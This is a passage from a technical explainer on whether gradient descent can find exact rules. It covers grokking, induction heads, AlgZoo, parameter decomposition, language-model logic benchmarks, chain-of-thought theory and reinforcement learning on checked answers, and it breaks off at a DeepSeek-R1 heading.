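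The error on the training pairs was already close to zero when the algorithm began to form, so it provided only a small gradient. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, probably drove the change, because the rotation method can solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not suddenly generalise on this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But with enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training and unseen pairs fell together.

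It is less clear why a network ends up using particular frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which parts of a network succeed because they start from favourable random weights. Networks also do not all use the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

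### Induction heads

Language models often have to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. After "Marie Curie … Marie", a good guess for the next word is "Curie". Transformers can do this with an induction head, a mechanism built from attention layers. An attention layer lets each position in a text gather information from earlier positions by comparing its "query" with their "keys" and copying a "value" from the positions that match.

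The mechanism has two parts:

1. In an earlier layer, each position copies the identity of the word before it. The position of "Curie" then also contains the information that "Marie" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the final "Marie" looks for a position that follows another "Marie". It finds "Curie" and copies that word as the prediction.

Neither part helps with this task on its own, because the second searches for information that the first supplies, and the first affects the prediction only through the second. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly during a language model's training.

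A simple calculation shows how gradual changes could produce such a jump. Suppose the two parts have strengths u and v, and the mechanism succeeds with probability u × v. The slope of this probability with respect to each strength is the other strength, much as in Barak and colleagues' idealised parity network. If both strengths start at 0.01, they grow exponentially at the same rate. Halfway through the time they need to reach full strength, each is at 0.1 and the success probability is 1%. It reaches 10% three quarters of the way through and rises to 100% in the last quarter. If both strengths started at exactly zero, there would be no slope, but small random weights are enough to start the growth.

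Gradient descent may therefore be able to learn a rule with two parts that are useless separately. But each extra part makes learning slower at the start. With ten parts that each start at 0.01, the first slopes would be 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸.

### Who found the explanation

In the modular addition experiment, people had to work out the explanation for the algorithm that gradient descent found. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one particular task. The measures also depend on knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would happen.

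Gradient descent might have found part of this explanation too, depending on how the candidate explanations were written. Suppose an explanation contains one wave with an adjustable frequency k, and the network uses k = 14. Over the 113 inputs, waves with different whole-number frequencies from 1 to 56 are uncorrelated, so 15 fits no better than 50. Between whole numbers, the fit rises and falls in small ripples, where gradient descent could get stuck. If the explanation instead contains all 56 frequencies, each with an adjustable strength, the squared error is bowl-shaped, as it is for a linear probe, and gradient descent can find the right strengths.

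The second form works because somebody has already guessed that the network uses waves. Choosing that form was a large part of the discovery, and Nanda and colleagues chose it by studying the network themselves.

### AlgZoo

ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of tiny trained networks that shows how hard it can be to explain a network without such a convenient pattern. ARC published it as a set of test cases for methods that aim to understand networks fully, and invited other researchers to try them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the longest on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a short list of hidden values, each computed by a ReLU.

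| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden values | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the weights instead of measured by running the network on examples. A very crude estimate for the largest network in the table would be 10%, since it chooses among ten positions.

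For the network with 10 weights, ARC used the weights to estimate the error rate accurately. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to draw a line between the cases where the first number is larger and those where the second is. In the regions that matter, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so its line almost coincides with the correct one. The network is wrong only in the thin wedge between the two lines. For normally distributed inputs, the wedge contains about 1 in 2π × 2,048 cases, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

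ARC also wrote down weights of +1 and −1 that solve this task exactly. These weights make the two hidden values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so whichever is positive identifies the larger number. Gradient descent had come very close to an exact rule but had not quite reached it.

One of ARC's two tests for a mechanistic estimate is whether it is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Running the network with 432 weights on 10,000 random examples takes only about 29 million multiplications and gives the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the squared error over the resulting networks.

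The other method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence remains. The total includes one bit for each check in the explanation that had an even chance of failing, and further bits if the network's accuracy is still surprising after the explanation. For the 10-weight network, the checks on signs and sizes add 18 bits. Two near-equalities of one part in 2,048 add 11 bits each, which brings the total to 40. ARC regards a network as fully understood when this total is no greater than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training used to find the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

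ARC explained the smallest network by checking every region in which it behaves linearly. This approach does not extend to larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

ARC found some clear structure in the 432-weight network. Two hidden values together track the largest number so far, with the maximum starting at zero. One stores the previous maximum and the other stores the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. After the inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 1.3, for example, they hold about 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to the maximum of 1.3. Three other hidden values each compute a maximum minus the newest input, and in two of them the maximum leaves out one earlier input.

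But the other 11 hidden values are mostly more densely connected, and ARC could not describe them in the same way or account for the errors in its approximations. ARC designed a network by hand that scores 99% on the same task, with 22 hidden values instead of 16, but could not explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC said that an estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo networks.

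This difficulty is almost the reverse of the one in the objection. ARC found the parts of the network that follow a neat rule, but got stuck on the parts that don't resemble any simple rule and on adding up many small errors.

### Splitting a network's weights by gradient descent

Some researchers have tried to hand part of the work of explanation to gradient descent. Sparse autoencoders describe the activations, which are the results of a network's calculations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights that do the calculating into separate mechanisms. Stochastic parameter decomposition, the method that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, works as follows:

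1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction.
2. For each input, small helper networks assign every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. The method multiplies each subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.
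4. Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the helper networks so that the altered network gives nearly the same output as the original. Other terms in the loss push the importances towards 0 and make the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

The importance is a relaxation of the yes-or-no question of whether the network needs this part for this input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the method, which kept a fixed number of parts for each input and switched off the rest. The parts it switched off received no gradient, so training could not correct a wrong choice. With random multipliers, nearly every part receives some gradient on every input.

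Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they largely knew in advance.

| Test network | Result |
|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | Five subcomponents matched the five directions, and 15 spare ones shrank to almost nothing |
| The same network with an added layer that copies its input | Five subcomponents for the directions and two for the copying layer |
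| 50 neurons that together compute 100 functions | One subcomponent per function in the first matrix, and 50 in the second that act as a single unit |
| A similar task spread over two or three layers | One group of subcomponents per function, spanning the layers |

In the first two tests, the directions matched almost perfectly, and their lengths were right to within about 3%. The earlier method had made the directions about 10% too short in the first test and had failed on the second. The results for networks with several layers still depended on the random starting point.

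The results also depended on the strength of the importance penalty. If it was too weak, many subcomponents were active for a single function, and if it was too strong, the method split one mechanism into several. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, where the researchers now work, acknowledges that they had tested the method only on networks where they knew what to look for. It is harder to tell whether the settings are right in a network that nobody understands yet.

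In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tried the method on an induction head, which is closer to a rule than a feature direction is. They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the symbol that followed it. The decomposition recovered both steps. One subcomponent was enough for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix, but the second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible symbols. Gradient descent therefore identified the weights behind an exact two-step procedure, though people still had to interpret them.

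### From toy networks to a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a revised method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method divided the model's 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed about 205 for each word or word fragment. Many of the subcomponents responded to a recognisable kind of text. Keeping only the needed subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

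The main revision was a harder test of which parts are unnecessary. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Random tests could miss damaging combinations of removals, so the new method uses gradients to search for the most damaging ones during training. A strict test also rules out a worthless solution that reproduces every output by giving each training example its own subcomponent, which amounts to a lookup table.

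The decomposition passed this test only in part. The difference from the original model's predictions, on a standard scale, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. So some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues want the method to be more robust, but argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because rare combinations can change the output through random noise in parts that hardly matter.

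Another problem is that the loss rewards explanations with as few parts as possible. If two mechanisms can each produce the same answer on their own, the method can keep one and omit the other. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) built a toy network with such duplicates, and the decomposition missed many of them. An explanation that omits a duplicate could wrongly predict that the behaviour would disappear if the first mechanism failed.

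Even a correct list of a network's parts would be only the start of an explanation. In their study of the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how information flows between subcomponents for a few behaviours, such as closing brackets. They did much of this by hand, and they had not yet explained how the parts interact through the network's nonlinear units.

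## 2022 to 2024: language models on multi-step logic, and what written steps change

Language models learn from large amounts of ordinary text, which contains many cues besides the rules of logic. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups tested whether these models follow rules on multi-step problems, and many of their results support the objection. Over the same period, theorists showed that writing down intermediate steps changes both what a network can compute and what it can learn by gradient descent.

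### A logic task with a known solution

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, created a class of simple problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, then asks whether a further statement follows. For example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If kind, then wise. If wise and calm, then happy. If brave, then rich.
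- Question: Is Alice happy?

An exact method called forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The first round proves that Alice is wise and the second that she is happy, so this problem takes two steps. Nothing proves that she is rich, so that statement counts as false. SimpleLogic problems take up to six steps and have up to 120 rules.

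Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer language model that read each problem and answered in a single pass. They first worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. With these weights, a standard BERT answered every SimpleLogic problem correctly, which shows that it can represent the rule. The same design works for problems of up to ten steps.

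They then trained BERT by gradient descent on problems made in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. The "answers first" method marks statements true or false at random, then picks facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but in different proportions. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
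|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A network that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both kinds of problem. Training on a mixture of the two did not fix this failure. The network trained on the mixture scored 95.6% on six-step problems from that mixture, but only 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed version of the answers-first method, in which statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

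### Why training settled on shortcuts

BERT had learned to use statistical shortcuts, such as the number of rules. An extra rule can make a new statement provable but never make a provable one unprovable, so a statement is more likely to be true in a problem with more rules. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" about half the time when there were 38 rules and 93% of the time when there were 80.

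The objection predicts that gradient descent will find no slope leading to a logical rule. Here it found a slope leading to statistical cues instead. A network can lower its loss by counting the rules in a problem, without any reasoning, and lower it further by combining several cues. When a problem had 15 facts, the answer was "true" 90.8% of the time. This rose to 97.5% if the average rule also had a certain length, and to 99.1% if there were also exactly 58 rules. Once a network has learned such cues, few errors remain to push it towards the exact rule. Training the Neural GPU on random sums had a similar problem, because long carries were too rare to affect training much.

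To confirm that BERT was counting rules, Zhang and colleagues built a training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. On this set, the original network's accuracy on six-step problems dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on the new set scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, up from 57.3%.

Removing every shortcut this way is impractical. If 99.1% of the problems in a group have the answer "true", a balanced set can use only the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones, so the researchers would have to generate about 56 times as many problems as they keep. Zhang and colleagues also argue that there are countless such shortcuts, some too complex for a person to identify.

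This is some of the clearest evidence for the objection, because the right weights exist and training did not reach them. But it applies to a network that had to do all its reasoning in one pass and learned only from final answers.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) examined models that write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. Its test, PrOntoQA, generates questions such as whether Fae the cat is herbivorous, given that cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous. Many questions use invented words such as "wumpus", so the model cannot rely on facts about animals from its training data. Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, a program can translate each written step into logic and check it.

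Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback. They ran 48 experiments with 400 questions each, and each model saw eight worked examples before every question. Only the newest InstructGPT model did better than chance, and most of its individual steps were sound. On five-step questions with invented words, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from earlier statements, and 5.9% were invalid.

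So the model had learned, mostly from ordinary text, a rule of inference that it could apply to meaningless words. That counts against the objection, since a slightly wrong version of this rule, such as concluding that every carnivore is a cat, would be useless. But on five-step questions, the model did no better than chance when the sentences appeared in the reverse order of the proof.

The model had learned to apply the rule, but not to plan which step to take next. Its first mistake was usually a valid step that did not help. After establishing that Fae is a carnivore, for example, it might infer that she is a mammal instead of inferring that she is not herbivorous, which would answer the question. It sometimes recovered, but the longer it spent off the right path, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He saw the same pattern when they combined several attempts at each question,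 and when their worked examples showed a search that backed out of dead ends.

When the questions used real categories and true statements, the model did much better, and five-step questions were no harder than three-step ones. It could use its knowledge of animals to skip steps. Skipping steps this way helps with familiar topics but makes right answers weaker evidence of reasoning.

*A2RBench* (2026) tests newer models on a different set of abstract reasoning problems, some of which also replace familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones. On a subset of 108 problems, GPT-5 was right 38% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 was right 23% of the time. GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens (words, word fragments and symbols) on average as GPT-5.4. Token count can't fully explain the scores, though, because GPT-5.2 used about as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and scored 18%.

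### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested models on three tasks with exact solution methods. The models had to multiply numbers of up to five digits, solve logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choose numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

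In early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. To test whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on the sizes it was trained on but did badly on larger ones. Continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, did not produce the delayed generalisation that other researchers had seen in modular addition.

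They also trained GPT-3 on examples that included the full working, digit by digit. Again it was almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on and failed on longer numbers, so the written steps helped training find a solution, but not a general one. One suggested cause was the way GPT-3 groups digits into tokens, but a smaller model that Dziri and colleagues trained from scratch with one token per digit also performed badly.

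Partly right answers revealed some of the patterns the models had learned. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, a number ending in 7 times one ending in 3 always ends in 1. The first digits of the two numbers supply about 79% of the information needed to predict the first digit of the product. Models often got these two digits right even when the full answer was wrong. A model can therefore lower its loss without learning the full calculation.

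Dziri and colleagues argue that the models matched patterns from training instead of applying a general method. Correct answers relied more often than wrong ones did on partial calculations that also appeared in the training data. This is only a correlation, but the written working is stronger evidence. After GPT-3 was trained on smaller multiplications, 82.3% of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems came with working that contained at least one error. In these cases the chain of thought did not fully account for the answer, though it may look like an explanation made of exact rules.

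The Neural GPU learned to multiply most numbers far longer than those it was trained on, so the failure on longer numbers is not a general limit of gradient descent. But the Neural GPU's design already adapted to longer inputs, so it had less to learn about length.

### School maths with small changes

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can still solve a school maths problem when only its details change. They turned 100 questions from a popular test, GSM8K, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an extra statement that does not affect the answer. The table shows four of the 25 models they tested.

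| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to GPT-4o. Smaller models often did worse on the changed questions than on the originals, which may mean that some of the originals had leaked into their training data. Critics argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues used the wrong statistical test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

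The irrelevant statements caused a much larger drop. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another question, o1-preview had to add up current prices, but it took off 10% because prices had been that much lower the year before, and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

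Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi mistake fits this explanation, since school questions rarely include a number that students should ignore. But the models misinterpret the question and then do the arithmetic correctly. So the mistake is better evidence about whether models apply exact rules in the right situations than about whether gradient descent can find those rules.

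The results with extra conditions also depend on the model. Phi-3-mini lost more than half its accuracy, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, stayed at about 94%. Further training can also change such scores, as Pennino et al. (2025) report in *From Reasoning to Code*. Their version of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs, raised a model's accuracy with two extra conditions from 29.8% to 67.3% when the model saw no worked examples. With one example, a standard version of reinforcement learning cut accuracy from 58.8% to 20.1%.

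### What written steps let a transformer compute

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a long chain of dependent calculations may need more layers than the network has. According to the summary in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known theoretical results place such transformers within a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates that can take a majority vote of their inputs. The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

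TC⁰ includes parity and multiplication, so this limit does not explain why they are hard for models. A better example of a problem that may be out of reach is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of rearrangements. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ circuits cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists.

Writing out steps removes the limit because the model runs through all its layers again for each new token, with everything it has written so far as input. The hand-built BERT could do ten rounds of forward chaining because it had twelve layers. A model that writes down each conclusion can keep going for as many rounds as it needs. For the cups, it can write their new order after each rearrangement.

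Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol, replaces it, and moves left or right. The simulation works roughly as follows:

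1. Each written token records the machine's current state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved.
2. To find the head's position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far.
3. To find the symbol there, it looks back to the last time the head was in that position.
4. It uses the state and the symbol to work out the next token.

The written text therefore serves as the machine's memory. These results show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

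### What written steps make learnable

The parity of 1011 is 1 because it has three ones, an odd number. Parity is hard to learn from final answers because a network that has identified only some of the relevant bits can do no better than guess. Written steps break the problem into parts that a network can learn separately.

| Step | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first bit 1, second bit 0 | 1 |
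| 2 | previous result 1, third bit 1 | 0 |
| 3 | previous result 0, fourth bit 1 | 1 |

Each step applies the same two-bit rule, XOR, which small networks could already learn by gradient descent in 1986. If the training data include all three results, each example trains the network on XOR three times rather than once on a four-bit rule.

The gain is much larger when the network must also learn which bits matter. Suppose the target is the parity of 25 bits out of 50. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of 25 bits, so the variance bound on gradients limits the signal to about 1/11,000,000 of G, the measure of how sensitive the network is to its weights. Each written step combines only two values. Even at the last step, when the network can use any of the 50 bits and 23 earlier results, it chooses among only 2,628 pairs. The bound then allows a signal as large as 1/51 of G.

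*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that gradient descent can learn to compute the parity of half the input bits in a polynomial number of updates when the training data include the intermediate results. Without them, the network does little better than guessing unless the number of updates is exponential.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for transformers. Their chain of thought combines bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, so each level covers twice as many bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach parity to a single-layer transformer if training uses teacher forcing, where the network sees the correct earlier steps even if it would have written something else.

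*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* also describes a way to solve parity without training on it. A transformer first learns an easier task, which amounts to telling whether a string's first and last symbols match. For two symbols, this is XOR with the answer reversed, so applying the trained network repeatedly to its own results gives the parity of the whole string.

These proofs weaken the objection but remove only part of the difficulty. The intermediate results specify which bits matter and in what order to combine them, so whoever wrote the training data had already broken the problem into steps. Ordinary text contains many such steps, in worked examples, proofs and instructions. But someone or something has to find the steps for a new kind of problem before a network can learn from them.

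Learning each step also doesn't guarantee success on longer problems, as GPT-3's multiplication showed. This failure may not be inherent in written steps, since *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a proof that training can produce reasoning that works on longer problems.

### Choosing a token rounds off small errors

Written steps also help a network with imprecise weights follow a rule exactly. At each step, a language model uses a softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then writes one token. If "1" has a probability of 0.8 and "0" has a probability of 0.2, and the model writes the more likely token, the text contains exactly "1", just as it would if the probability of "1" were 0.999.

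Small errors can build up without rounding. In the +1/−1 form of parity, each step multiplies the running result by the next bit. Suppose the network passes this result along as a continuous number and each multiplication shrinks it by 5%. After 100 steps, less than 1% of the signal remains, and a little noise can reverse its sign. If the network instead rounds to +1 or −1 after every step, each multiplication starts at full strength and the losses don't accumulate.

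A hard choice normally blocks gradient descent because it has no useful slope. Training on written steps avoids this because the training text already contains the correct tokens, and the network only has to make them more likely. The usual loss for a token with probability p is −log p. This loss falls smoothly as p rises, from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.22 at p = 0.8 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, even though the token itself is discrete.

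The weights therefore need only favour the right token by a clear margin, just as imprecise waves were enough for exact addition modulo 113.

Rounding works less well when a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because a wrong token with a probability of 20% appears one time in five. Dziri and colleagues used a common compromise, sampling only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. Any token with a probability above 70% is then always chosen. Even so, rounding makes large errors permanent. If the wrong token is slightly more likely than the right one, the text will contain the wrong token and no sign that the choice was close.

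### How errors add up

If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the chance that an n-step answer is right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, any fixed error rate per step makes a long enough chain of reasoning likely to fail. But cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows chains about ten times as long, so a small improvement per step can have a large effect on long problems.

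Dziri and colleagues proved a version of this argument that allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the largest chance that a model on the wrong track returns to the right one. The chance of being right after n steps, sₙ, then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

Over many steps, the limit on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that a model recovers only by luck, so c is much smaller than ε and accuracy falls almost to zero. The conclusion changes if the model can detect its mistakes. The next table uses an error rate of 1% and a recovery chance of exactly c.

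| Chance of recovery per step | Right after 100 steps | Right in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Checking each step before continuing has a similar effect. Suppose a checker catches 90% of mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model try again after each mistake it catches. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Doing each step three times and taking the majority answer instead raises the success rate to 97%, if the attempts are independent and a wrong answer is accepted only when at least two attempts agree on it.

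A checker for the final answer can also help. If each attempt at the whole problem succeeds 37% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds about 90% of the time. The extra attempts help only if the checker can recognise a correct answer, which is often easier for a formal proof or a program than for an ordinary argument.

### When errors are not independent

Average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how often whole answers are right. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right on problems of 100 steps. If errors are independent, it gets about 37% of answers right. If every problem contains exactly one wrong step, it gets none right. If one problem in 100 goes wrong at every step and the others are perfect, it gets 99% right.

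A model's mistakes often have a common cause. A model that misreads the kiwi question will probably misread it again, so asking three times and taking the majority answer may only increase confidence in the wrong answer, 185. Having the same model check the answer won't catch the error if it misreads the question in the same way.

Some steps are also much harder than others. In PrOntoQA, the model rarely made an invalid inference but often went wrong when several valid inferences were available. Its success therefore depends more on the number of such choices than on the total number of steps. Saparov and He found that the model became less likely to recover the longer it spent off the right path, so assuming a fixed chance of recovery is also too simple.

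A mistake in one step doesn't always make the final answer wrong. When GPT-3 multiplied correctly, its working often contained errors, and some of InstructGPT's correct proofs included invalid or unhelpful steps. In such cases, multiplying the accuracies of individual steps underestimates the model's reliability.

Finally, the model partly determines how many steps it writes. Smaller steps are easier to get right, but a solution then needs more of them, and extra checking can introduce new mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined three models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and found that each seemed to do best on maths problems when it reasoned neither too little nor too much.

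## 2024 to 2026: training language models on checked answers

Training on written steps requires someone to write them first. From 2024, AI companies increasingly trained language models on problems where they could check only the result, and left the models to find their own steps. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution, an automatic test accepts or rejects it, and gradient descent makes accepted solutions more likely. The test that determines the reward may compare a number with the known answer, run a program, or send a proof to a proof checker.

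Training on checked answers looks like the worst case for gradient descent, because the reward is either 1 or 0 and a solution with one wrong symbol can score the same as nonsense.

### How a yes-or-no test gives a slope

A language model gives every possible text y a probability p(y), which depends smoothly on the weights. Let R(y) be 1 if the test accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. R jumps between two values, but the model's expected reward is an average over everything it might write:

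E[R] = Σ p(y)R(y)

The weights affect only p(y). A small change in the weights changes each probability a little, so the expected reward has a slope even though the test has none. Nobody can add up this sum over all possible texts, but a developer can estimate its slope from a few samples:

1. R(y) does not depend on the weights, so ∇E[R] = Σ R(y)∇p(y).
2. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), so ∇p(y) = p(y)∇log p(y).
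3. Substituting this into the first line gives ∇E[R] = Σ p(y)R(y)∇log p(y).
4. That sum is the average of R∇log p over texts the model writes, so

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log p]

With a policy gradient, the developer samples some solutions, tests them, and moves the weights in the direction that makes each accepted solution more likely. The calculation doesn't use the slope of the test, so the test can be any program.

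Suppose a model has one adjustable number z and writes the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its expected reward is p, whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). The formula gives the same result. The model is right with probability p, in which case the reward is 1 and ∇log p is 1 − p. Otherwise the reward is 0, so the average is p(1 − p).

Earlier program searches smoothed a discrete choice in the same way, using a softmax over candidate rules, but they had to run every candidate. A policy gradient runs only the candidates the model writes, so the set of possible candidates can be far too large to list.

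Gradient descent can also reinforce habits that help only sometimes. Suppose a model checks its working on half of its attempts, and checking raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%. On average it earns the reward on 15% of attempts, and this rises steadily to 20% as it checks more often. A proof with one bad line earns nothing, but a model that writes fewer bad lines earns the reward more often. The objection's third premise can therefore hold for proofs without holding for the weights of a model that writes them.

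### Problems that are too hard to learn from

A smooth slope can still be too small to use, because if the model never succeeds, the developer has no accepted solution to reinforce. The table shows how often at least one of 16 independent tries succeeds.

| Chance of success per try | Batches with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.998% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% |

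A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores about 3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the useful problems are those the model solves some of the time.

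Training on easier problems can help a model learn harder ones. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds on 0.1% of tries. If training on shorter problems with the same kinds of step raises the accuracy per step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem on 35% of tries, and nearly every batch contains a success. The shorter parities in a staircase function help in the same way.

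A network with random weights has almost no chance of solving even the easiest problems. If it chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens, it will write a particular ten-token solution about once in 10⁵⁰ tries. Developers therefore first train the model to predict ordinary text, which is called pretraining. The pretraining loss has a slope at every token, so the model can improve without first completing a whole solution by luck. If pretraining raises the probability of each of the ten tokens to 80%, the model writes the solution on 11% of tries, and training can switch to rewards for checked answers.

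*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial reasoning problems, so the researchers could control what the model saw at each stage. Reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could already do.

### DeepSeek-R1

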